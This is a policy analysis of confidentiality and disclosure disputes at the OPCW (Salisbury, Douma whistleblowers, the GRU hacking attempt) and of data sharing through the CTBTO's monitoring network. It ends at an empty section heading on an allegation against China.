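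Spiez could not defend itself because, as its spokesman Andreas Bucher told TASS, it had a contractual duty of confidentiality and could "not say, or confirm or deny anything" (*Swiss Spiez Laboratory 'bound to OPCW for confidentiality', says spokesperson*). He said that only the OPCW could answer. The OPCW had already refused a Russian request to name the laboratories. Speaking for the Swiss government, Olivieri Lozano did not confirm that Spiez had taken part, but said that its scientists would not have written a report in the language that Lavrov claimed to be quoting.

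Üzümcü opened the Council meeting of 18 April by saying that the secretariat would not respond publicly to the statements of individual governments. But he did respond in his concluding remarks, which the OPCW published in the same document. He said that the precursor was in the control sample and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. He added that two laboratories had found it there and reported it, as they should have, that the OPCW's report reflected this, and that they had identified no other chemical.

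This explanation is plausible, because a laboratory that finds a chemical in a control sample is supposed to report it, and someone who did not know which sample was the control could easily misread the result. Public evidence does not show whether Lavrov misread it or knew it came from the control.

Nölke told the Council that Lavrov's statement was either true and a breach of the Confidentiality Annex, in which case Russia should explain how it got the information, or false and an attempt by Russia to mislead people about the secretariat's integrity. But the statement could also have been partly true, since laboratories had reported the precursor.

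Russia may not have needed a spy to learn this. If the classified report described the control sample, as Üzümcü implied, Russia had received that description legitimately. It might also have guessed the laboratory. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on chemical disarmament from The Trench, notes that the Swiss foreign ministry had all but revealed Switzerland's role in March. A leak or theft is also possible. The Netherlands later accused Russian officers of having tried to hack the OPCW in April, which Russia denies. Even if Lavrov took the result from Russia's own copy of the report, he was not free to announce it.

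### Why the OPCW found it hard to reply

Lavrov raised doubts about the investigation in only a few sentences. To answer him, the OPCW had to reveal that it had used a control sample, what the sample contained and that two laboratories had reported those contents. Laboratories that read this answer now know one of the controls the OPCW has used, so the OPCW has a reason to use a different one next time.

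Even then, the public had only Üzümcü's word for his explanation. To prove it, he would have had to publish the laboratories' measurements and the list showing which sample was which. Those documents could have identified the laboratories and would probably have revealed the structure of the nerve agent, which the summary had withheld. Saying nothing would have been worse, because it would have looked like an admission. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reports that Russia's foreign ministry was still sceptical on 19 April.

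Member governments could judge the explanation better than the public because they had the classified report and a technical briefing from Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW's laboratory. But they could not use what they knew in a public argument. In a statement in the records of the United Nations (2018), a speaker, evidently Russia's representative, complained that Britain had chosen an open meeting of the Security Council, where discussing the report's contents would have broken the OPCW's rules. The speaker then listed what the report did not contain, such as details of the patients' treatment. Listing omissions also reveals something about a secret document, and an opponent who thinks the list is wrong cannot quote the document to correct it.

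The OPCW could have made Lavrov's claim much less effective by adding a sentence to the summary stating that the laboratories had also correctly identified the chemical in a control sample. The sentence would not have had to name the chemical or the laboratories.

### From the classified report to the public treaty

The name of the nerve agent soon entered public discussion. According to The Trench, Lavrov used the agent's specific designation in a speech on 14 April. In May, Üzümcü told members that the agent's structure had appeared in open literature, though not peer-reviewed research, and that scientific magazines were speculating about it (OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018)).

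It may still have made sense to leave the structure out of the summary, because when several versions of a formula are in circulation, readers can learn from official confirmation which one is real. But secrecy also made it harder for people to protect others, since hospitals and emergency services can prepare better if they know what they may face. Üzümcü asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to collect what was known about detecting these agents, treating victims and cleaning up contamination.

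The agent was also missing from the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Using it was already illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But companies and customs officers cannot apply special controls to a chemical that only holders of a classified report can identify, so members had to describe these agents in a public text to put them under the controls.

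Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. The Executive Council agreed on 14 January 2019, the first time it had approved a change to that schedule since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). Russia called the proposal politically motivated and too narrow. Ambassador Shulgin told the Council that Russia's own proposal covered five families, including those two (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, 2019).

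In the same speech, Shulgin described the types of measurements that British scientists had given the OPCW and cited a numbered paragraph of the classified Amesbury reports. The OPCW published his statement at his request. The detail was minor, but it became public through a diplomat's argument, without a decision to declassify it.

On 27 November 2019 the conference of all members adopted both proposals by consensus. After a difficult year, the adoption took a few seconds (CBW Events, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, 2019). No state had to ratify the change, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The new controls, which cover the Salisbury agent, took effect on 7 June 2020 (Wilson, in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

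The OPCW kept the agent's identity out of its April 2018 summary, but about nineteen months later its members added the agent's chemical family to the treaty's public schedules of controlled chemicals. They did not declassify the report, which would normally have required Britain's consent under the OPCW's rules, whereas the conference of all members could decide on the schedules. The decision covered only what the controls required. A customs officer needs to know which chemicals are listed, but not which laboratories tested the Salisbury samples or what the patients' blood contained.

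## The Douma leaks and the attempted hacking of the OPCW

The OPCW had to answer an accused government over Douma, a town near Damascus, as it had over Salisbury. It also had to answer two of its own inspectors, who believed that managers had kept evidence out of a report on an alleged chlorine attack there. Internal documents began to appear online in May 2019. The OPCW investigated the disclosures, and a tribunal later found that it had treated one of the inspectors unfairly.

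In April 2018, while OPCW staff were working on both cases, Dutch military intelligence stopped what it called a Russian attempt to break into the organisation's network.

### Two reports on Douma

Dozens of people died in Douma on 7 April 2018 during a Syrian government offensive to retake the town from opposition fighters. The United States, Britain and France blamed a government gas attack and bombed Syria that month. Syria and Russia said that rescue workers had staged the attack at America's behest, according to Trends MENA's *Syria refutes watchdog report of 2018 chemical attack*.

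The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. The mission published an interim report in July 2018 and a final one on 1 March 2019. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and thought the chemical was probably chlorine.

The mission did most of its analysis between the two reports. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), in its last seven months the mission examined many of its witness interviews and received sample results. In late 2018 it consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The OPCW's case against the two inspectors depends largely on this timing, because neither saw all the later evidence.

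### What the inspectors objected to

Ian Henderson, a South African engineer, was serving at the OPCW's command post in Damascus when the mission arrived. He helped it take samples and measurements and process two gas cylinders found in Douma. One lay on a bed under a hole in the roof, and the other on a balcony beside a hole into the room below. Photographs suggested that both had fallen from the air. Henderson made his own study and concluded that someone had more likely placed them by hand, which would suggest that opposition fighters had faked an attack.

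The final report did not mention his study. According to Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019), the OPCW said the study fell outside the mission's mandate because it pointed towards who was to blame. The OPCW passed the study to a new Investigation and Identification Team, which was allowed to assign blame.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Whether the cylinders fell from an aircraft bears on who was responsible, but also on whether there was an attack at all, and the mission had itself asked experts about the same two cylinders. The OPCW could have answered more convincingly that it preferred the work of three outside specialists to that of one employee who had not seen their results.

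The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, is an organic chemist who wrote most of the first draft of the interim report. He objected mainly to the treatment of medical evidence. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists about the victims. Maté, who writes for The Grayzone, an outlet that has championed the two inspectors, describes the consultation in *‘Highly Protected’* (2026). By his account, the victims appeared to have collapsed at once, in piles, with heavy foaming at the mouth, and the toxicologists thought that this did not fit chlorine. He says they also raised the possibility that the scene was staged.

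The final report left out both the opinion and the trip to Germany. Whelan (2026) adds that it left out a finding that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site were no different from those expected in nature. He argues that the missing evidence would have reversed the report's conclusion.

That claim is too strong for the evidence he presents. Doubts about how people died do not show that nobody released chlorine, and Whelan says his protest to the director general, Fernando Arias, was about scientific bias, not whether an attack had happened. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a hostile account of the dissenters, his draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack. Even if the mission was right about chlorine,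 readers of its report had reason to want to know that experts it consulted had disagreed, and why it set their opinion aside.

The two sides also disagree about the interim report. The draft was more than 100 pages long, and managers decided to publish a 34-page version and hold back the rest for further analysis. Maté says senior officials first tried to issue a doctored version, and that Whelan stopped them with an email of protest. The OPCW says Whelan had some initial concerns but then agreed in writing to the text it released. Both accounts could be largely true, because an inspector can accept a compromise in July and still object to a different report the following March.

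### How the documents came out

On about 13 May 2019, Henderson's assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who doubted the attack. That October, Whelan used the pseudonym "Alex" to present his evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels, at an event organised by the Courage Foundation, which has close links to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published ten documents over several weeks from late November.

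Al-Bab complains that this sequence made independent scrutiny difficult, because supporters treated Whelan's claims as fact for a month before anyone else could read a document. Governments were probably no better able to check the claims. In a statement to a meeting at the United Nations (2020), an inspector, evidently Henderson, described "serious misgivings" within the team by the time of the interim report. He said that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard, and he wanted scientists and engineers to resolve the matter.

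Russia may have seen Henderson's assessment early. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before it appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter criticising the Douma investigation. Al-Bab finds the letter's points about the cylinders remarkably similar to Henderson's. This is some evidence that Russia had seen the assessment, but Russian engineers could have made the same points from the same photographs.

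### The investigation of the leaks

Arias ordered an investigation in July 2019. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators (Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). They interviewed 29 people and examined documents, emails and a USB drive. The published report refers only to Inspectors A and B. Inspector A is Henderson, and Whelan has confirmed that he is Inspector B.

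According to the OPCW, Henderson asked companies about an engineering study without permission. The mission's leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. He then went to university professors and told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. A senior official later approved the work in writing, but the investigators concluded that Henderson had misled that official too, by saying that the professors would receive only public material. The USB drive he gave them contained documents and images classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's top level. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

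The finding against Whelan was narrower. After leaving the OPCW at the end of August 2018, he continued to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The report calls both men's breaches "deliberate and premeditated".

The investigators did not establish who had given Henderson's assessment to the website, although its publication had prompted the inquiry. They found an "insufficient evidential basis" for blaming either Henderson or Whelan. Neither man gave evidence, and Henderson would not name the colleagues who had seen his text. The OPCW describes this as a refusal to cooperate. Al-Bab gives a slightly more favourable account of Whelan, reporting that he answered the invitation with questions and demands about the inquiry's procedure and scope.

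The inquiry followed the OPCW's breach procedure, in which the director general investigates the secretariat's own staff. This was awkward because the two men had accused the secretariat of suppressing evidence. Using outside investigators only partly solved the problem, because they were still assisting the director general's deputy.

The report says the breaches were serious because others had misused the assessment to question the OPCW's competence and credibility. It does not mention any witness, expert or company harmed by the disclosures. There was still a danger, because the mission kept witnesses anonymous for their protection, and Highly Protected files on a USB drive were outside the OPCW's control. But embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, and by relying on it the report invites suspicion that the secretariat was protecting itself.

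Arias went further when he presented the findings to governments, saying that the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and that their conclusions were wrong. The investigation supports the claim that they had incomplete information, but it does not show that they were wrong, because it was about confidentiality and did not test their science. Whelan could tell without seeing the later evidence that the final report had left out the toxicologists he had met.

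The dispute continued after the report. In written testimony to the United Nations, Henderson contested the OPCW's portrayal of him, according to Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020), which takes his side. In April 2020 Syria sent the secretariat a list of questions about the investigation and asked for them to be published (OPCW (2020)).

### The finding of responsibility in 2023

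In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team published its report on Douma, after nearly two years of work. The team found that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped gas cylinders on residential buildings, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. It traced the helicopter to the Dumayr airbase and said the helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit. The United States, Britain, France and Germany praised the work as independent and unbiased, while Syria rejected the report as false.

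The team also consulted an unnamed toxicologist and reported that the victims' symptoms were "overall, consistent" with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos of the dead. He also says that the OPCW has never rebutted the Germans' opinion. If he is right, the two expert opinions are based on partly different evidence, and the OPCW has not explained publicly why it prefers the toxicologist's.

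The 2023 report is the most complete official account, and it contradicts Henderson's suggestion about the cylinders. But staff of the OPCW, the organisation the dissenters had accused, wrote the report, so it could not settle the matter for people who already distrusted the OPCW.

New evidence may come from Syria. Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has let inspectors into suspected weapons sites and handed over the old programme's papers. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, says the Syrian people suffered from these weapons and calls for accountability. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). The new government has its own reasons to blame the old one, but it also holds records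 that no outside inspector could see in 2018.

### The tribunal's ruling

The two men faced only light penalties because they were former employees. Arias censured Whelan and barred him from working for the OPCW again. Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organization, a UN agency whose administrative tribunal hears employment disputes involving international bodies. According to Al-Bab, the tribunal ruled in late 2025, but the judgment attracted little attention until April 2026.

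The tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions against Whelan and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. He had originally sought €350,000. The tribunal found that the OPCW had punished him without properly telling him what he was accused of. Almassian supports Whelan and Al-Bab is scathing about him, but they agree that he won on due process and that the tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma.

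The judgment may also affect the 2020 report. Al-Bab understands that the tribunal called for the report to be withdrawn because of flaws in the disciplinary procedure. In May 2026, Al-Bab found that the report was still on the OPCW's website.

The case also revealed more about how the OPCW had handled the dispute. Maté quotes a submission in which the OPCW complained that Whelan's letters to Arias contained information from toxicology experts, which was classified as Highly Protected and "was not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship. The submission confirms that the report left the information out, as leaked documents had already indicated, but it doesn't show why or whether the toxicologists were right.

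L'Antidiplomatico's *Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, an Italian article that relies on Maté, says that the OPCW dropped its accusation about the leak during the case and argued instead that Whelan had broken the rules by sending emails within the organisation about the missing toxicology. The change may have been less abrupt than this suggests, since the 2020 report had already found too little evidence that he gave anything to the website and had based its finding on his contacts with staff.

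Those contacts matter more than the leak for judging the rules. If Whelan could not discuss the toxicologists' opinion with a senior official who had no need to know it, he could discuss it only with people who already had a need to know, and they were mostly the people whose report he was criticising.

### Where an inspector could record a disagreement

Paragraph 62 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules of verification allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their final report (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). The Brussels panel of October 2019 used the same phrase when it called for all the Douma inspectors to be able to report their "differing observations" to the member states.

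But this rule is of limited use to an inspector who wants all members to know about a disagreement. The final report under paragraph 62 is confidential and goes to the inspected state and the director general. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) show that it is usually a standard form for visits to sites that handle listed chemicals, with a classification marking on each page. A dissent attached to that form would be on record, but most governments would not automatically see it.

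It is also doubtful whether the rule covered Douma. The treaty's separate provisions for investigating alleged attacks require the final report to summarise the factual findings and describe how the team reached them (Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), but they do not mention differing observations. A lawyer could argue that the general rule applies to every kind of inspection, but neither the OPCW's investigation report nor Whelan's account suggests that anyone tried to use it. Henderson was not formally a member of the mission, and Whelan had left six months before the final report came out, so even a broad reading of the rule might not have helped them.

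The regime therefore had a detailed procedure for punishing disclosure, but no clear one for putting a technical disagreement about an alleged attack before the member states. Whelan tried to improvise one. By his own account, he wrote to Arias in March 2019, soon after the final report came out, and received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to arrange a meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands, but Arias's chief of cabinet suggested another letter instead. Whelan thought the chief of cabinet had a conflict of interest, because he had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the air strikes on Syria.

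Arias replied on 7 June, after Henderson's assessment had leaked. Whelan says the reply addressed none of his concerns but reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan emailed the two colleagues who had gone to Germany with him and asked them to help him raise the matter. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who passed on Arias's instruction to "not engage with this person". Whelan learned of this only when the OPCW gave the correspondence to the tribunal.

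There was a respectable reason for the instruction, though it looks bad. The leak inquiry had begun in July, Whelan was told on the same day that he was a suspect, and an employer would not want possible witnesses to discuss the case with him. That would have been a reason to have someone else answer his scientific objections, but Whelan says he never got an answer.

In 2020 the OPCW announced remedies that dealt only with disclosure: more confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff that they understood their obligations, and a review of its rules, including a comparison with six other international organisations. The published list did not include a way for staff to record a disagreement.

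A short annex to the final report could have dealt with Whelan's main complaint by stating that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the deaths did not match chlorine poisoning, and explaining why the mission had reached a different conclusion. It need not have named the toxicologists or any witness. If that was still too sensitive to publish, the OPCW could have classified the annex and sent it to all members, as it did with the full Salisbury report.

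Such annexes carry risks. Governments nominate or know many of the specialists who work for international bodies, and a government that feared a finding might encourage a friendly inspector to dissent. A dissent could also mislead readers. Henderson wrote his assessment without the later evidence, and a reader could have mistaken it for an official finding. A dissent would therefore need to state what evidence its author had and had not seen, and the team would need the chance to reply alongside it. Russia and Syria would have quoted the annex, but they quoted the leaked documents anyway, and those came without the mission's reply.

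### The attempt to enter the OPCW's network

The Dutch government announced on 4 October 2018 that its military intelligence service had disrupted a cyber operation against the OPCW on 13 April, with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and British counterparts. The military service attributed the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*). According to the longer announcement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), four officers had set up specialised equipment near the OPCW's offices and were preparing to break into its network. The announcement does not say that they obtained any files.

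The Netherlands expelled the men in April. The head of the military intelligence service, Onno Eichelsheim, said they were not immediately prosecuted because the operation was a military one, not a police one (The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught in hacking* (2018)). In October the foreign minister summoned the Russian ambassador, and the defence minister called on Moscow to stop undermining other countries' cybersecurity. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also condemned Russia's cyber operations (Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018)).

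Russia denied that the men had attacked anything. Its foreign minister, Lavrov, said a few days after the announcement that they had been on a routine trip and that their detention looked like a misunderstanding. The Dutch had caught the men near the headquarters with hacking equipment, and data on a seized laptop suggested that someone had also used it in Switzerland against the World Anti-Doping Agency, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). But the evidence came from an intelligence service, and because the Netherlands expelled the men, no Dutch court examined it.

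It is not clear what the team was looking for. The day before the Dutch intervened, the OPCW had sent its classified Salisbury report to members, and its inspectors were on their way to Douma. The Dutch say they stopped the men while they were still preparing, which suggests that the operation was not the source of the claim Lavrov made about the Salisbury samples the next day.

The OPCW's breach procedure was of little use against this kind of threat, because the director general cannot discipline a foreign intelligence officer. Arias said it was not the first time the OPCW had been a target. The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands in a statement and noted that the host country is responsible for protecting the headquarters. That arrangement worked in April 2018, but an organisation open to every state relies on one member's intelligence service for its security, and Russia has little reason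 to regard that service as neutral.

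## The CTBTO: monitoring data for every member state

The dissenting inspectors in the Douma case complained that managers had chosen which evidence governments would see. The CTBTO's secretariat has much less control over what governments see, because it offers every signatory the raw recordings from its stations along with its own analysis. A government that distrusts the analysis can have its own scientists repeat it.

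A state gains access to the monitoring data by signing the test-ban treaty, even if it never ratifies it. The United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, can therefore examine the same recordings. Countries that have not signed, such as India and North Korea, have no right to the data.

### From a station to Vienna

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the shaking from an underground explosion within minutes. Monitoring stations send their recordings over a dedicated network of satellite and land links to the International Data Centre at the CTBTO's headquarters in Vienna.

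A recording from one station is rarely enough to locate the source of a signal. Computers at the data centre first search each station's recordings for signals, then work out which signals from different stations came from the same event. As more data come in, members receive a series of products, which the CTBTO describes as follows:

| When | What members receive | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
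| 1 hour after the event | First automatic event list | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| 4 hours | Second automatic list | Also infrasound stations, and auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request |
| 6 hours | Third automatic list | Any data that arrived late |
| Within 2 days | Reviewed Event Bulletin | Analysts' corrections to the automatic results |
| About 3 days after a station collects an air sample | Reviewed Radionuclide Report | Experts' review of the radioactivity measurements |

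The automatic lists let a government start examining a suspicious event within the hour, but they contain errors that analysts later have to correct. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Chernenko that artificial intelligence already helps the analysts pick out weak signals from the background.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings can show that something exploded, but not reliably whether the explosion was nuclear. To find that out, analysts look for radioactive particles or gases, especially certain forms of xenon, which can seep out of the ground after an underground test. The wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. Analysts then use weather data to trace the air back to the area it may have come from.

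Radioactive evidence of a nuclear test can arrive weeks later or not at all. Dozens of the network's stations recorded the shaking from North Korea's 2009 test, but no station detected any radioactivity from it. About eight weeks after the 2013 test, a station in Japan detected xenon.

### Each government's own conclusion

The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the states, but it lets the data centre use agreed criteria to screen out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting. This saves a small country from checking thousands of events, but it also means the secretariat's methods influence which ones get attention. The raw data stay available, so a government that thinks the filter has removed the wrong event can still examine it.

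A state can also ask the centre for free expert help in identifying the source of an event, and may supply its own data. The result counts as the requesting state's product, but all the other states may see it, including any state that the requesting government wants to accuse.

This arrangement protects the secretariat from accusations of a biased verdict, which both Russia and Syria made against the OPCW. But nobody at the CTBTO can settle a dispute. Each of the 188 governments may reach its own conclusion, and those without seismologists may follow an ally. North Korea's six tests were not a hard case for the system, because North Korea announced them all.

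### What the treaty keeps confidential

Article II of the treaty contains familiar confidentiality clauses. The organisation must work as unobtrusively as it can, ask only for the information it needs and take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military activities. Each state must give special handling to anything it receives from the organisation in confidence, and use it only in connection with the treaty.

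Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, all parties receive information from the verification system, subject to the protection of civil and military secrets. Secrecy therefore needs a reason, whereas the IAEA keeps information secret by default and gives its Board specific information as an exception. Article IV also says that nothing in the treaty restricts the international exchange of data for scientific purposes.

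The rules are much stricter when inspectors enter a country. An on-site inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, which could include a weapons laboratory or an air base, and inspectors may bring cameras, radiation detectors and drilling equipment. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve each inspection. Its only purpose is to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, gather facts that might help identify who was responsible.

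The inspected state may use managed access, much as under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. For example, it can limit radiation measurements to the types and energies that matter for the inspection, since a detailed reading near a stored warhead could reveal what it contains. It can also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in all. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there breaks the treaty.

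The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft inspection report before other governments see it, and to identify information that it considers irrelevant and wants kept within the secretariat. The director general must accommodate its proposals "wherever possible" and attach its comments to the report, which then goes to every party. Inspectors may also attach differing observations, so a dissenter in Henderson's or Whelan's position could reach every party.

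None of this has been used in a real inspection, because the treaty is not in force. In autumn 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a CTBTO practice inspection in Namibia. Floyd told Chernenko that one group played the inspectors, another the inspected state and others the governments that had requested the inspection. Such an exercise can show whether the procedures work when everyone involved wants them to, but a government hiding a test will use its 48 hours differently.

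### Why states tolerate open sharing

The stations mostly record earthquakes, ocean noise, storms and traces of radioactivity in the air. Their locations are public because the treaty lists them. From a seismic record of a mining region, a foreign government can learn when somebody blasted, but not what the mine earns or who buys from it.

A host would also gain little by withholding data, because the stations that matter most for detecting any test it conducts are often in other countries. North Korea hosts no stations, but the network detected all its announced tests. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the events at the centre of the 2026 allegation against China, and that recording would have gone to Vienna even if China had withheld everything from its own stations.

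The data can still do some harm. Reactors and other civilian plants release xenon too, and the measurements may reveal something about how they operate. An accident at a secret military site can also leave a trace. A state planning a hidden test can use its access to see how clearly the network recorded the last one, and adjust its methods. This risk comes with giving a suspected state the same evidence as its accusers, and it is tolerable as long as the records do not help anyone build a bomb.

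Research in this field can also endanger the researcher. Novak (2026) reported in *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini* that the American seismologist Youlin Chen stood accused of espionage in China and could face life in prison or the death penalty if convicted. The case centred on a paper about mysterious tests. A government may regard an analysis as sensitive even when it tolerates the sharing of recordings, though an accusation against one scientist does not show that the CTBTO's data contain secrets.

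### Equal access and unequal capacity

Only authorised users in each member state can see the data, which they reach by logging in to a secure account. Each state nominates its users on an official form, submitted by its diplomatic mission or main contact point, according to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. The government therefore decides which of its own scientists get access, and it may leave out a university seismologist who has criticised the ministry.

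National data centres do most of the practical work. Norway's is NORSAR, a foundation with decades of experience distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. Jamaica's is the Earthquake Unit of the University of the West Indies, which ordinarily deals with local earthquakes. Both centres have a right to the same recordings but differ in how many people they have to study them.

The CTBTO's network links its stations to more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres. Even this combined figure suggests that many of the 188 signatories have no direct link, although a state can also use the data through an account. A state without trained staff can do little more than read the bulletin, so it depends on the secretariat's interpretation, which the right to raw data was supposed to make unnecessary.

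The secretariat has tried to narrow the gap by giving out free software, "NDC in a box", for receiving and analysing the data. The CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a larger programme that the secretariat started in 2022. The programme sets up accounts, installs computer systems in poorer, landlocked and small island states, and trains staff. Two courses in 2024 had participants from countries including Bolivia, Yemen, Niger and Ukraine. The European Union and Monaco have helped pay for the programme.

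Training analysts is more useful at the CTBTO than it would be at the IAEA, where analysts from governments outside the Board would have little to analyse. But a few courses won't make Niger as capable as Norway or the United States. The United States also has its own satellites and sensors, and the treaty lets states use information from such national means without requiring them to share it.

### Researchers

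Scientists outside government can apply for data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018), a conference abstract, mentions peaceful uses such as counting and tracking marine mammals and following radiation around the world, and describes contracts signed since 2011. Scientists who work with the recordings also help the CTBTO by noticing errors and developing better ways to separate explosions from noise.

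Access is free but conditional. The CTBTO's *vDec* explains that an organisation, usually not an individual, must submit a research project. If the secretariat approves it, everyone who takes part must sign a confidentiality contract, as must the person legally responsible within the organisation. Under the conditions:

- researchers receive only the data the study needs, for a limited period and area;
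- no more than three authorised persons may request data, and the CTBTO must know their nationality;
- nobody may pass the data on to third parties;
- researchers may publish their results but not the raw data.

The last two conditions make it harder for other scientists to check a published study, because they cannot get the recordings from the researchers who wrote it and would need a separate contract. The scheme accepts only scientific projects that the CTBTO considers viable, so it would probably turn away a journalist who wanted to examine a suspicious event.

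Seismic data may not need this much protection, since so many governments already have them. The best reason for the contract is probably political. Hosts agreed to share recordings with other signatories for a defined purpose, and some might be less willing to share them if anyone could use them for any purpose. The contract lets the secretariat give outsiders access without reopening that agreement. A public archive of older seismic recordings would still be worth considering, because they must become less useful to someone trying to hide a test as the stations and methods improve.

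### Tsunami warnings and Fukushima

Member states accepted a faster way to share data for tsunami warnings. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, many of them in places that received no warning, the states let the CTBTO send data to warning centres on a trial basis. They made the arrangement permanent in 2006, and Japan signed the first formal agreement in 2008. The centres receive seismic and hydroacoustic data directly and continuously, because warnings would come too late if diplomats had to approve them first.

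This arrangement was in use on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. No comparable arrangement existed for the radioactivity that followed. The CTBTO's radionuclide stations, which could measure tiny amounts of it, tracked its spread over the next few weeks across the northern hemisphere and into the southern Pacific. The measurements went to governments and their data centres. Scientists and journalists asked for them to be made public, but the secretariat had no mandate to publish them.

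Later in March, the CTBTO began to share data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization. Governments also released some information. Austria's weather service, for example, used the CTBTO's measurements to estimate how much radioactive iodine and caesium had escaped, and published the estimates. Whether people learned what the network had found depended partly on what their national institute chose to tell them.

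The data contained no weapon design or company secret that would have made publication dangerous. Caution was still respectable, because the stations can detect quantities far too small to harm anyone, a map of "radiation" spreading over California could frighten people who were in no danger, and the CTBTO's staff are not responsible for health advice. These concerns justify publishing the figures with an explanation rather than withholding them.

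The two responses differed because members had agreed years earlier on who would get tsunami data and for what purpose, but had to settle the same questions for radiation data during the emergency. In 2012 the CTBTO joined the committee through which international organisations coordinate their response to nuclear accidents. The public still has no general right to the measurements.

### When Russian stations fell silent

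An explosion on 8 August 2019 at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear engineers and two military personnel. Russia said the accident involved an isotope power source, a device that uses heat from radioactive decay. The United States later said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. If the American account is right, foreign experts could have learned something about a secret reactor from measurements of the released radioactivity.

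Three of the CTBTO's seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded the explosion. Two days later the CTBTO's radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, in western Russia, stopped sending data. Their Russian operators reported technical problems. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo, further east, stopped on 13 August.

Four failures in less than a week, after an accident that released radioactivity, are hard to explain as coincidence, but no public evidence settles whether somebody ordered them. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, argued, without relying on a technical excuse, that sending data from the stations was voluntary for any country and that the accident was no concern of the CTBTO.

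His position had some legal basis. The treaty was not in force, so Russia was not yet obliged to supply data, and the network exists to detect nuclear test explosions, not accidents. But a host that withholds data whenever they become significant weakens everyone's confidence in the rest of the data. The network would lose most of its value if other countries did the same.

The missing data could conceal only part of what had happened, because other recordings of the explosion were already in Vienna and Norwegian authorities reported radioactive iodine near the Russian border. Staff in Vienna monitor the status of every station, so they could see the gap, and it drew attention to the accident. The stations later resumed transmission.

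Russia has generally cooperated since then. It completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty, and Floyd told Chernenko that Russia continues to run them and send the data to Vienna. Open sharing has evidently survived one serious lapse. But a host can switch off a station much more easily than it can conceal a document that 188 governments already have, and the secretariat can do little more than ask the host to switch it back on.

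### The allegation against China

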